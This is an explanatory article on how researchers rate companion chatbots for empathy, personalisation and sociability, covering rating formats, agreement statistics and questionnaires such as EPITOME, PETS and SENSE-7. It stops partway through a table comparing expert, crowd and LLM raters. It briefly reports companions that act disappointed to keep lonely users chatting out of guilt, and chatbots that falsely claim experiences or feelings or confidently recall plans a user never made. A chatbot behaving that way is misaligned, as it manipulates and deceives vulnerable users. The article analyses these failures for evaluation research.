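# How researchers rate the empathy, personalisation and sociability of companion chatbots

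## Companion chatbots and the ways their conversations are rated

A companion chatbot is a conversational program that people use mainly for company rather than for tasks. It may work by text, by voice or through a robot. Microsoft's XiaoIce, which went live in China in 2014, is an early large-scale example. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that its main design goal was to be "an AI companion with which users form long-term, emotional connections". Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Companionship* that Replika, an app marketed for companionship, grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024.

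Companion chatbots are hard to separate from ordinary assistants. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 202 heavy users of Replika and of ChatGPT, the general-purpose assistant, and interviewed 30. Some people used Replika as a writing aid, and some confided in ChatGPT. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) notes that companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software, and distinguishes companions by their relational purpose. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines companions by capability. It covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes simple voice-command speakers and bots that only do customer service. When rating conversations, how people use a chatbot matters more than how it is branded, because someone who talks to ChatGPT for company wants much the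 same from it as a Replika user wants from Replika.

Companion chatbots are also hard to evaluate because people use them for company. Caldarini, Jaf and McGarry (2022) point out in *A Literature Survey of Recent Advances in Chatbots* that an assistant's developers can check whether it did what the user asked, and how efficiently. Unlike a train booking, a chat about the grandchildren has no task to complete, and getting through it quickly would, if anything, be a failure.

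XiaoIce's engineers measured conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between user and chatbot in one sitting. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) put the expected figure at 3 to 7 for task systems and 10 or more for social chatbots, and Zhou and colleagues reported 23 for XiaoIce. The count is objective and easy to collect, but things other than a good conversation can raise it. Zhou and colleagues concede that bland replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can stretch a conversation, so they average over one to six months, reasoning that few people return to a boring chatbot. This averaging doesn't correct for chatbots that pressure users to stay. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) points to earlier work on companions that act disappointed when a user leaves. Ten extra turns from a lonely person who stays out of guilt count the same as ten from someone who stays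 for pleasure.

### Empathy, personalisation and sociability

Researchers therefore also ask about the quality of the conversation itself. Perceived empathy is how far a person judges that the chatbot understood and responded to their feelings and situation. Zhou and colleagues define empathy itself as the capability to understand or feel another person's experience from within that person's frame of reference. Nobody can observe that capability in a transcript, so people can report only how a reply seemed to them. Personalisation means adapting a conversation to one user, including correctly using what that user said before. Sociability is how well the chatbot behaves as a conversation partner, for example by showing interest, asking follow-up questions and making small talk.

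Many companion chatbots are meant for older adults. For *Qualitative Analysis of Conversational Chatbots to Alleviate Loneliness in Older Adults*, Rodríguez-Martínez, Amezcua-Aguilar and colleagues (2023) spoke with 42 people aged 65 to 80, most of them widowed. One wanted simply "someone to talk to". A 78-year-old widow who wants the same might mention to her chatbot during the week that her husband, Tom, always cooked on Sundays. On Sunday evening, she tells it that she has laid two places at the table again. The chatbot answers, "That must have been a painful moment. Grief often catches people in small habits like that."

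Most readers would call this reply empathetic. But it is not personal, because it would suit any widow and leaves out Tom and his Sunday cooking, which she had mentioned. Nor is it very sociable, since it gives her nothing to answer. A reply such as "Sunday was Tom's day to cook, wasn't it? What did he make?" would be personal and sociable, but some raters would object that it ignores her grief. If the chatbot had called him Jim, the attempt at personalisation would have failed, and the reply would probably have seemed less empathetic too.

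Researchers differ in how they separate empathy, personalisation and sociability. Zhou and colleagues put personalised replies under social skills. *ComPASS* (2026), a benchmark for support systems that can call on outside tools, scores empathy separately from fit with the user's preferences. *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025) has no sociability category in its prompts on empathy and curiosity, but it defines curiosity as showing interest and asking questions, which is close to sociability. Two studies may therefore use the same word, such as "empathy", for different qualities, or different words for the same quality.

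### Who rates, and what they rate

A user rating comes from the person who held the conversation. Only that person knows whether they felt understood, so their answer carries the most authority on perceived empathy. An outside rating comes from someone who only reads or hears the conversation. Outside raters may be lay people, often crowdworkers paid to do short online tasks, or experts, who may be trained dialogue researchers or counsellors. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, note that experts agree with one another more and notice smaller differences, but are harder to recruit. They add that neither group is necessarily the people the system is meant for.

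The person chatting with the bot may not be an ordinary user. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, crowdworkers chatted while playing a character from a two-sentence description. Their scores are user ratings by definition, although they took part for pay rather than companionship.

Researchers can also compute a score with a formula. BLEU, a measure first used in machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a reply shares with a reference reply. *Before and After ChatGPT*, a review of emotional-support systems by Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), lists a much-cited 2020 system whose developers reported BLEU alongside empathy, relevance and fluency. In the Sunday example, there are dozens of good replies to the widow, but a dataset typically holds only one, so a kind answer in different words would score close to zero.

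The newest kind of rater is the LLM judge, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text) instructed to score or compare conversations. *EmoHarbor* (2026) gives its judge a description of the user and the full dialogue, and instructs it to score from 1 to 5 as if it were the user and had just finished talking. This is still an outside rating, because the judge did not take part in the conversation. The prompts in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* use a scale of 1 to 12 for empathy but 0 to 100 for curiosity, so raw scores are not necessarily comparable even within one study.

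Raters can score one reply, one conversation or weeks of use. Scoring each reply catches small differences, but repetition and self-contradiction show up only across turns, and Smith and colleagues warn that a conversation is more than the sum of its replies. Overall scores depend on the rater's memory, and psychologists have found that people give extra weight to what came at the beginning and at the end. The conversations in Smith and colleagues' experiments ran to six turns on each side, which is enough to notice a chatbot that repeats itself but far too few to learn whether it will remember a person the user mentioned days earlier. The user whose chats Zhou and colleagues reproduce began to treat XiaoIce as a companion only after seven weeks.

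### Scores and choices

Raters most often score a whole conversation on a Likert scale, a set of ordered answers such as 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The main alternative is pairwise comparison, where raters pick the better of two replies or conversations. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) described Likert scores for whole conversations and pairwise choices between single replies as the two most common forms of human evaluation at the time.

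Choosing between two items is easier than scoring them, because the rater only has to compare them. To give Likert scores, she needs her own steady standard of what a 4 is, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues. Standards also drift, so researchers often have to re-test old systems next to new ones. A rater who meets a very good chatbot first may mark the next one down, and a new group of raters may be more generous than last year's.

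Pairwise comparison also has drawbacks. It shows which of two chatbots raters prefer but not how good either one is, so a cold and forgetful chatbot can still win if the other is worse. It also suits short samples better than long-term use, because a user can hardly spend two months with each chatbot under identical conditions and then choose between them.

Smith and colleagues tested five combinations of these formats and found that none was best overall. Choosing between replies turn by turn worked well when one system's replies clearly fitted the conversation better. Choosing between whole conversations worked better when the difference emerged only over several turns, such as a tendency to give longer answers. Scoring one system at a time worked well when otherwise similar systems differed slightly in quality, such as two versions of different sizes. A study that finds no difference between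 two companions may therefore have missed one because of the format it used.

### Reliability and validity

Ratings are reliable if they are consistent, so that two people reading the same reply, or one person reading it twice, give it the same score. They are valid if the score tracks what it is meant to measure. Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, state that an instrument cannot be valid unless it is reliable, but it can be reliable without being valid. For example, raters who give long replies high marks for empathy simply because they are long could agree perfectly while measuring length instead of empathy.

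Medical researchers can sometimes check a measure's validity against a gold standard, such as what a surgeon finds on opening the abdomen. Perceived empathy has no gold standard, and the closest substitute is the user's own report. *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a sensible fallback for such cases, used in a study of whether doctors could assess seriously ill children over a video link. The researchers measured how well video and bedside observers agreed, without assuming that the bedside doctor was correct, and compared this with how well two bedside observers agreed with each other. The two figures were about the same. The same reasoning applies to an LLM judge, because its agreement with a person is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people agree.

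### Measuring agreement with kappa

Agreement can be measured as the share of items on which two raters match, but this makes the raters look more reliable than they are. As McHugh recounts in a paper on rater agreement, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out in the 1960s that raters who do not know the right answer will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this.

Take two raters who each label the same 100 chatbot replies as empathetic or not.

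| | Rater B: empathetic | Rater B: not empathetic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: empathetic | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: not empathetic | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 80 + 5 = 85 replies, so raw agreement is 0.85. To find chance agreement, keep each rater's totals and imagine that the labels fall at random. The UCSF chapter pictures each rater drawing jellybeans blindfolded from a jar mixed in the proportions of her own verdicts. Both would draw "empathetic" with probability 0.88 × 0.87 = 0.7656, and both "not empathetic" with probability 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.0156. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.7812. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

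kappa = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.0688 / 0.2188 ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 1977, the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed a popular set of labels in which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", though they based the cut-offs on opinion, not evidence.

Kappa is only 0.31, despite raw agreement of 0.85, because both raters said yes nearly all the time and would often have agreed by chance. In one of UCSF's examples, two radiologists agree on only 75% of X-rays, yet their kappa is 0.43, because their verdicts are more evenly divided and chance would have produced less agreement. Some statisticians have called it a paradox that lower agreement can give a higher kappa. Of the 20 replies in the table that at least one rater rejected, both rejected only 5. The raters agree that most replies are fine but agree little on which ones are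 not, which is what a developer would most like to know. The other 15 replies are split almost evenly, with 8 rejected by one rater alone and 7 by the other, which suggests that the raters see different things. A split of 14 to 1 would have meant that one rater was stricter, which training might have corrected.

Companion studies are prone to this effect because a chatbot tuned for warmth will get many yes ratings. A low kappa may then reflect either careless raters or uniform replies, and it is hard to tell which without the underlying table of ratings.

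On a 5-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as the same level of disagreement as a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit for smaller disagreements. With the usual linear weights, an exact match gets full credit, a one-point gap gets three quarters, two points a half, three points a quarter, and four points none. These credits apply to both the observed and the chance agreement, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. Some researchers square the gap instead, which raises the credit for a one-point gap to fifteen sixteenths. Because the same ratings can give different results under different weights, a weighted kappa is hard to interpret if the weights aren't reported.

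### Cronbach's alpha and the ceiling effect

Kappa compares raters. Cronbach's alpha compares questions. Researchers rarely trust a single question, so *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), for instance, has four statements about how personal a chatbot felt. Alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1, shows how closely the answers to such a set move together. In its standardised form it depends on just two things, the number of questions k and their average correlation r:

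alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Adding questions raises alpha even if the average correlation between them stays the same. With an average correlation of 0.5, four questions give an alpha of 0.80 and eight give 0.89. Adding questions can even hide the fact that a scale measures several unrelated things. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, cites a calculation for weakly correlated questions that cover three unrelated things, in which alpha is 0.28 with six questions and 0.64 with eighteen.

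Tavakol and Dennick report that published thresholds for an acceptable alpha range from 0.70 to 0.95, and caution that a value above 0.90 may mean the questions repeat one another. For example, asking whether the chatbot was warm, kind and caring will produce a high alpha but only about as much information as a single question. Tavakol and Dennick also stress that alpha is a property of a particular sample's answers, not of the questionnaire. A questionnaire with an acceptable alpha among students may not have one among people of 80, so researchers should calculate it for each new sample.

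None of these statistics can correct for a ceiling effect, which occurs when scores crowd at the top of a scale, so that good and very good systems look the same. If 20 people try a pleasant chatbot and 17 of them give it 5 out of 5 for empathy, those 17 cannot give a higher mark to a much better chatbot they try a week later. The average can rise only through the other three. The researcher may report that the improvement made no difference, when the scale had little room to show one. A pairwise comparison might have detected the difference, since a person who would give both chatbots a 5 can still say which she would rather talk to.

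## The questions used to measure empathy, personalisation and sociability

Several of the questionnaires that researchers now use to rate chatbots were first designed to rate people, such as whether a volunteer on a support forum had written a kind reply, or whether someone had listened well to another person's troubles at work. Researchers designed others specifically for robots and software. Despite looking alike, the questionnaires differ on basic matters, such as whether giving advice is empathetic and whether asking a question counts as empathy or as sociability.

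### Judging the words of a reply

The simplest way to measure empathy is to ask raters a single question. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 short conversations between crowdworkers. In each conversation, one worker described a situation in which they had felt a given emotion, such as pride or loneliness, and the other responded. Rashkin and colleagues trained dialogue systems on these conversations and asked raters whether the systems' responses showed "understanding of the feelings of the person talking about their experience". Raters answered from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Two further questions covered relevance and fluency.

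The empathy question doesn't specify whether warmth, advice or a follow-up question should count, so raters have to decide for themselves. They may also struggle to rate empathy separately from relevance and fluency, which the other two questions cover. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts answered all three questions about 50 of the conversations. Kumar and colleagues measured the overlap between the answers with the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in one answer that the other two predict. The factor was above 10 for every question, which means the other two answers predicted more than 90% of the variation in each.

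In *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) split empathy into three parts. Their framework, EPITOME, adapts scales from face-to-face therapy to written replies between strangers on Reddit and on TalkLife, a peer-support platform. For each part, raters score a reply 0 if it doesn't communicate that part of empathy, 1 if it does so weakly and 2 if it does so strongly. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the levels with replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

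| Part | What it covers | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | Warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | Understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | Questions about what the person has not said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

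In each row, the more specific reply earns the higher mark. A reply that only gives advice ("Try talking to friends") or only states facts scores 0 in every row. There is no total score. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) also treats the parts as three separate tasks, which is sensible because a 2 does not mean the same thing in each. Of the 10,143 replies in Sharma and colleagues' data, 2,672 got a 2 for interpretations and only 293 got a 1, so in practice raters used that scale almost as a yes-or-no question. For emotional reactions, 3,844 replies got a 1 and 609 got a 2.

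Sharma and colleagues measure what they call *expressed* empathy, which they acknowledge may differ from the empathy perceived by the person seeking support. They did not ask seekers what they perceived, because questioning people in distress carries ethical risks. EPITOME gives credit for naming a feeling without checking with the seeker that it is the right one, so "This must be terrifying" scores a 2 even if the seeker is mainly embarrassed.

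Kumar and colleagues also wrote their own questionnaire, Lend an Ear. It draws on research into doctors' conversations with patients and on motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. Raters answer six questions on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Three are about good listening: how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, and paraphrased to show understanding. The other three are about faults: giving unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, and dismissing the other person's emotions.

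The questions about faults identify replies that merely sound friendly. In one conversation the supporter wrote "we all wish things were different", and the experts marked this as dismissive because it turned one person's trouble into everybody's. On a scale made up only of good qualities, that reply would get the same low mark as one that was just bland. The paraphrasing question is too narrow. A chatbot can do well on it by repeating the user's words, which is easy for a language model, but gets no credit for showing it has understood by asking exactly the right question.

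EPITOME and Lend an Ear contradict each other about self-disclosure. In EPITOME, Sharma and colleagues count "I also have anxiety attacks at times" as part of a strong interpretation, because describing a similar experience communicates understanding. On Lend an Ear, the same sentence could get a bad mark for shifting the focus. The sentence is false when a chatbot says it, but neither instrument has a question about honesty.

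### Asking how a reply feels

A different approach is to ask how a response affects the person who receives it. The nine Perceived Empathy items come from *AI can help people feel heard* (2024). In that study, people described a complex personal situation in a voice recording, received a written response from a person or from Microsoft's Bing Chat, and rated how heard it made them feel. Outside raters then judged the responses on 7-point scales. They answered six questions about how much the response would make the recipient feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen, and three about emotional support, practical support and the effort that went into the response.

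For the first six questions, a stranger has to predict someone else's feelings, which is harder than spotting a question or a piece of advice. These questions also mean nearly the same thing. Kumar and colleagues found variance inflation factors above 10 for eight of the nine items, so a study that reports gains on "validated", "affirmed" and "accepted" has probably counted one gain three times. The effort question is better suited to rating people than chatbots, which produce a long, careful-looking letter in seconds.

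In *Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale (PETS)*, Schmidmaier, Rupp and colleagues (2024) present a scale that users answer in the first person. They argue that earlier researchers had mostly reworded scales for human empathy without checking that they still worked, and that observers judge empathy less well than the people it is aimed at. They started afresh from interviews with experts, collected 100 candidate items and cut them to ten over several rounds of testing. Users answer on 101-point sliders from strongly disagree to strongly agree.

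In the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale, six "emotional responsiveness" items state that the system considered the user's mental state, seemed emotionally intelligent, expressed emotions, sympathized with the user, showed interest in the user, and supported the user in coping with an emotional situation. Four "understanding and trust" items state that the system understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and that the user trusted it. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Schöberl and colleagues, 2025) later added a German version.

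PETS has no item on memory or on faults such as dismissiveness. Some of its items also measure more than empathy. For example, it asks about trust, but people may trust a pill reminder without finding it empathetic. Users who find a chatbot's displays of feeling fake could still agree that "The system expressed emotions", which would raise its score. The items were selected largely by people who listened to recorded scenarios, although Schmidmaier and colleagues intend the scale for people who have just used a system.

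*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the mix of items matters. In this experiment, 234 participants each told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a recent difficult feeling. Before the chatbot gave its suggestion, some participants saw five seconds of "thinking" text about being supportive, some saw text about relying on expert knowledge, and some saw none. The instructions that generated the suggestion were the same for everyone. The average PETS scores, out of 100, were as follows.

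| "Thinking" shown | Emotional responsiveness (6 items) | Understanding and trust (4 items) | All ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 49.1 | 65.4 | 55.6 |
| Expert | 39.2 | 71.6 | 52.2 |
| None | 35.2 | 61.7 | 45.8 |

The supportive version clearly beat both others on emotional responsiveness. The expert version came first on understanding and trust, though only its lead over the version with no thinking text was too large to put down to chance. The overall score is a weighted average that gives 60% to emotional responsiveness, matching its share of the questionnaire (six of ten items). If emotional responsiveness had counted for 40% instead, the supportive and expert versions would have almost tied, at 58.9 and 58.6. The supportive version's overall lead of three and a half points therefore depends as much on the mix of items in the questionnaire as on the chatbots.

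Lee, Shin and Yoo (2026), in *Empathy in action*, report a more general criticism, that PETS lacks a deep theoretical basis. They prefer an index adapted from an early-1980s questionnaire in which people describe their own empathy. One of its four parts is personal distress, the unease felt in a tense situation. In their survey of 200 people in South Korea, those who found their chatbot more emotionally expressive also attributed more distress to it. This is a reason for caution about PETS, which treats expressed emotion as simply good.

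### Visible behaviour and inner states

*SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these instruments. Suh, Le and colleagues collected the components of empathy from psychology, neuroscience and earlier work on robots, and grouped them by similarity into seven dimensions. Users rate each dimension from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), or mark it as not applicable. The last column below matches each dimension to the definitions of empathy, personalisation and sociability given earlier, and is not part of SENSE-7.

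| Dimension | What the chatbot should demonstrate | Closest quality |
|---|---|---|
| Affective understanding | It recognises the user's feelings | Empathy |
| Cognitive understanding | It grasps the user's point of view, goals and intentions | Empathy |
| Response appropriateness | It adapts its response, including when to give advice | Empathy |
| Prosocial expression | It is concerned and wants to help | Empathy |
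| Interest | It is curious about the user's experiences and attentive to them | Sociability |
| Contextual understanding | It considers the user's own history, beliefs, preferences and culture | Personalisation |
| Relational continuity | It recalls details from past conversations and works them into this one | Personalisation |

Suh and colleagues give an example for each of the last two rows. For contextual understanding, the chatbot explains something in detail because the user has said they value clarity. For relational continuity, it asks how last week's big presentation went. Neither reply needs to mention a feeling, but both depend on knowing the user, and the second depends on memory. Suh and colleagues have reasons to call this empathy, since counsellors seem more empathetic as they get to know a client. But they averaged all seven dimensions to get one empathy score per conversation,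 so a chatbot with a better memory would score higher even if it were no better at responding to feelings.

Suh and colleagues deliberately worded every dimension to concern what the chatbot demonstrates. In most questionnaires on human empathy, people respond to items about themselves, such as "It upsets me to see someone being treated disrespectfully". A chatbot can produce a response to that item, but the response would not be evidence that it was upset. Users cannot look inside the system either, so they can fairly judge only what they typed and what came back. Suh and colleagues add that questions about a machine's feelings encourage people to believe that it has some.

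The questions are worded around behaviour to keep inner states out of the measurement, but this only partly works. Prosocial expression measures whether the chatbot demonstrates a desire to help, and one of the model replies is "I really care about your well-being". A chatbot can therefore earn a high mark by claiming an inner state.

The instruments treat advice in four different ways. EPITOME gives no credit for it, Lend an Ear marks it down if nobody asked for it, the Perceived Empathy items include a question on practical support, and SENSE-7 includes one on whether the advice came at the right moment. SENSE-7 seems closest to ordinary life. A man who complains that his hearing aid keeps whistling probably wants to know how to stop it, and three sentences about how frustrating that must be might irritate him. The drawback of SENSE-7 is that only the user can judge whether the moment was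 right.

### Feeling known and being remembered correctly

Felt personalisation is the user's sense that the chatbot knows them, while accurate personalisation is the chatbot's correct use of what they have told it. A single question can't separate the two. Questionnaires measure felt personalisation. *The Adaptation Paradox* uses four statements to measure how personal a chatbot felt, and even ratings of relational continuity, which is explicitly about recall, reflect the user's impression of how well the chatbot remembers.

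A chatbot can seem personal without remembering anything about the user. "Family obviously means a great deal to you" will feel personal to almost anyone. Users may also never notice when a chatbot uses its memory well, such as by leaving walnuts out of a recipe because of an allergy mentioned a month ago. If it confidently reminds someone of a plan she never made, and she isn't sure herself, she may rate its memory highly. This is a particular worry with users whose own memory is failing.

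Checking accuracy requires a record of earlier conversations. Suppose something the user had said before was relevant ten times in one week. The chatbot brought up an earlier detail on seven of those occasions, six times correctly, and missed the other three. It was right in 6 of 7 attempts (86%) but correctly used only 6 of 10 opportunities (60%). A developer needs both figures because a chatbot that rarely mentions earlier conversations can still score 100% on the first.

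Researchers also categorise a chatbot's memory in different ways. Lee, Shin and Yoo asked 166 chatbot and voice-assistant users in the United States and South Korea when their assistant had seemed to empathise with them, and some described it remembering an earlier conversation. The researchers classed remembering as active listening and used "personalisation" only for fitting a response to the user's needs. By their definition, a chatbot could score well on personalisation without remembering earlier conversations.

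People do not always want a chatbot to remember them. Cox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people felt less judged by a chatbot that presented itself as unable to remember them. A user may rate a chatbot lower because it accurately recalled an embarrassing confession, so a low rating is not necessarily evidence of a faulty memory.

### Whose sociability?

The best-known sociability questions for older users come from the Almere model, which the Dutch researcher Marcel Heerink and colleagues published in 2010. The model is meant to predict whether older people will accept assistive robots and on-screen agents. According to *Instruments for Measuring Psychological Dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of such questionnaires, Heerink's team adapted the items for care-home residents from a general model of why people take up new technology. Four statements measure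 perceived sociability: the robot is a pleasant conversational partner, it is pleasant to interact with, it understands me, and it is nice.

Three of these four items are about pleasantness, and the third item would fit just as well in an empathy questionnaire. None mentions curiosity, follow-up questions or small talk, so a robot that did nothing but agree could score well on all four.

Studies that use the Almere model don't all ask the same questions either. *Technology Acceptance of a Social Robot (LOVOT) Among Single Older Adults*, a study plan for Hong Kong and Singapore, takes 11 of the model's 40 statements. *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults* uses 21 variables. For *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, researchers turned the statements into workshop questions. After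 a scene in which an older woman comes home from a family visit and tells a robot about it, they asked participants whether their own relatives would find the robot fascinating or boring. Such questions are a good way to start a discussion, but the answers can't be compared with scores from the original scale.

*Understanding Communication Preferences of Information Workers in Engagement with Text-Based Conversational Agents* (Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) defines levels of sociability by what the chatbot does. At level 1 it sticks to the task and shows no interest in the user's life. At level 2 it briefly expresses interest but asks nothing. At level 3 it asks follow-up questions about the user's experiences, and at level 4 it asks several and tries to build a relationship. At level 5 it adds small talk and shows deep curiosity. An outside rater could assign a transcript to a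 level fairly easily, although a chatbot that asks ten questions and never makes small talk would be hard to place.

The levels measure how much of a trait a chatbot shows, so a 5 is not necessarily better than a 3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote them as settings on a slider, which 327 employees of a large technology company adjusted to suit uses such as coding, scheduling and wellbeing. For most of the traits they could adjust, average preferences peaked around the middle level, though they varied by use. People who wanted more sociability also tended to want more empathy (correlation 0.51). Because these were office workers choosing settings for a chatbot at work, and only 41 of them were 56 or older, the results are weak evidence of how much small talk a retired person living alone would like.

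The study also points to three separate things that "sociability" can mean: how sociable the chatbot is, how sociable the user is, and how sociable the user would like the chatbot to be. These can affect one another. A talkative user gives the chatbot stories to ask about, so the same software looks more sociable with her than with a man who answers in single words. He may like a chatbot that keeps the conversation going, or he may feel interrogated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe earlier work in which very agreeable people tended to prefer agreeable chatbots, while less agreeable people did not show the opposite preference. Researchers therefore need to measure the user's temperament separately, before the conversation starts. Suh and colleagues did this for empathy, giving participants questionnaires about their own empathy before they rated the chatbot's.

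### One conversation on three instruments

Suppose the widow from the Sunday example tells her chatbot that she tried the library's Thursday coffee morning and hated it. A week later, she tells it that her friend Joan has moved away and that the house is very quiet on Thursdays. The chatbot says it feels really sad for her and that this must be lonely, and suggests the library's Thursday coffee morning. She says she doesn't like walking into a room full of strangers. The chatbot says that must be daunting, and suggests arriving early.

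The marks below are one plausible set. An outside rater who has read only this conversation gives the marks in the first two rows, and the widow gives those in the third. On Lend an Ear, high marks for advice, self-focus and dismissal are bad.

| Instrument | Marks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| EPITOME (0 to 2) | Emotional reactions 2, interpretations 2, explorations 0 | Warm and perceptive, but asks nothing |
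| Lend an Ear (1 to 5) | Validation 4, elaboration 1, paraphrasing 2, unsolicited advice 5, self-focus 1, dismissal 1 | Kind, but in a hurry to fix things |
| SENSE-7 (1 to 5) | Affective understanding 4, cognitive understanding 2, response appropriateness 2, prosocial expression 4, interest 1, contextual understanding 1, relational continuity 1 | Kind words from something that was not listening last week |

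On EPITOME, the chatbot gets top marks for two of the three parts and loses no marks for the advice, because it came with sympathy. Lend an Ear penalises the advice heavily. The SENSE-7 marks average 2.1, mostly because the chatbot recommended something she had told it she hated. The outside rater could not have known that, and would probably have given the coffee morning some credit as a thoughtful local suggestion. A developer who relied on EPITOME alone would teach the chatbot to ask a question, but in a later conversation that question might well be whether she had thought of trying the library.

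## Crowdworkers and experts who rate transcripts

Researchers have traditionally given their questions to outside raters, which lets several people read the same conversation and lets the researcher check whether they agree. But rating other people's chats is dull. In *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2024) collected ratings from 46 students who had chatted with the bots themselves, but several rounds of recruiting produced only eight students willing to rate other people's chats.

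### How an outside-rating study works

Rashkin and colleagues tested their EmpatheticDialogues systems in 2018 by drawing conversations at random from data they had kept out of training and having each system supply a reply. Later studies have mostly elaborated on this procedure. Random sampling gives a fair picture of a system's typical reply, but it can also produce mostly decent replies, which make kappa hard to interpret. Researchers who want to study the raters themselves often choose conversations with a wide spread of scores instead, although the sample's average score then no longer describes the collection it came from. Kumar and colleagues, for example, took 50 conversations from each of three published collections: 10 from the top quarter of earlier scores, 10 from the bottom quarter and 30 from the middle.

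Researchers next hide who or what wrote each reply. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, note that people who don't know the source often judge language models' replies more empathic than human ones, but that recipients feel less heard when a reply is labelled as AI. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, told their raters only at the end that a language model had written everything they had read. Hiding the source rarely works completely. In that study, the model replied as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role, and raters correctly guessed which in 48% of cases, compared with 33% by chance.

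Rashkin and colleagues gave their 221 American crowdworkers only a line or two of instructions on each question. Each worker saw at least ten replies, each from a different system chosen at random, and scored every reply for empathy, relevance and fluency before moving on to the next. Mixing the systems spreads a harsh rater's low marks across all of them.

Careful researchers have two or more people rate some of the same items and calculate how well they agree before trusting any average. Rashkin and colleagues published no agreement figure. They collected at least 100 ratings per system and reported averages with standard errors, which show how far an average might move if the study were repeated. Standard errors don't measure agreement, because an average of many ratings can be precise even when the raters disagree widely. One system's empathy score rose from 2.31 to 3.25 after training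 on EmpatheticDialogues, a gain of more than five standard errors. The best system in the main comparison scored 4.03 and the human replies 4.19, a gap of only about one standard error, which is too small to show a real difference.

Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. The formula for Cronbach's alpha can also be used to predict the reliability of that average, with raters replacing questions and one rater's reliability replacing the average correlation. If one rater has a reliability of 0.3, the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.81. The formula assumes that disagreements are random. If two raters disagree on principle, adding more people like them makes the average steadier, but it still combines incompatible opinions.

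### Three experts, a crowd and a language model

Kumar and colleagues (preprint 2025; *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) used a similar procedure to compare kinds of rater. They took 50 conversations for each of four question sets: EmpatheticDialogues, EPITOME, Perceived Empathy and Lend an Ear. The supporter in all 200 conversations was a person, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

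The four sets contain 21 questions in total. Three experts each answered every set's questions about its own 50 conversations, giving 1,050 answers per expert. The experts, who all co-authored the study, were two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The crowd ratings for three of the sets came from the original studies. For the fourth, Lend an Ear, Kumar and colleagues recruited 150 new crowdworkers.

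Three language models also answered the questions: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in versions from August 2024 to March 2025. Their scores were similar, so Kumar and colleagues used Gemini's for the main comparison. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalised disagreements by the square of the gap between scores. They compared the experts with one another in pairs, and Gemini and the crowd with the median of the three experts' scores.

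| Question | Expert with expert | LLM with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifting the focus to oneself (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
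| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
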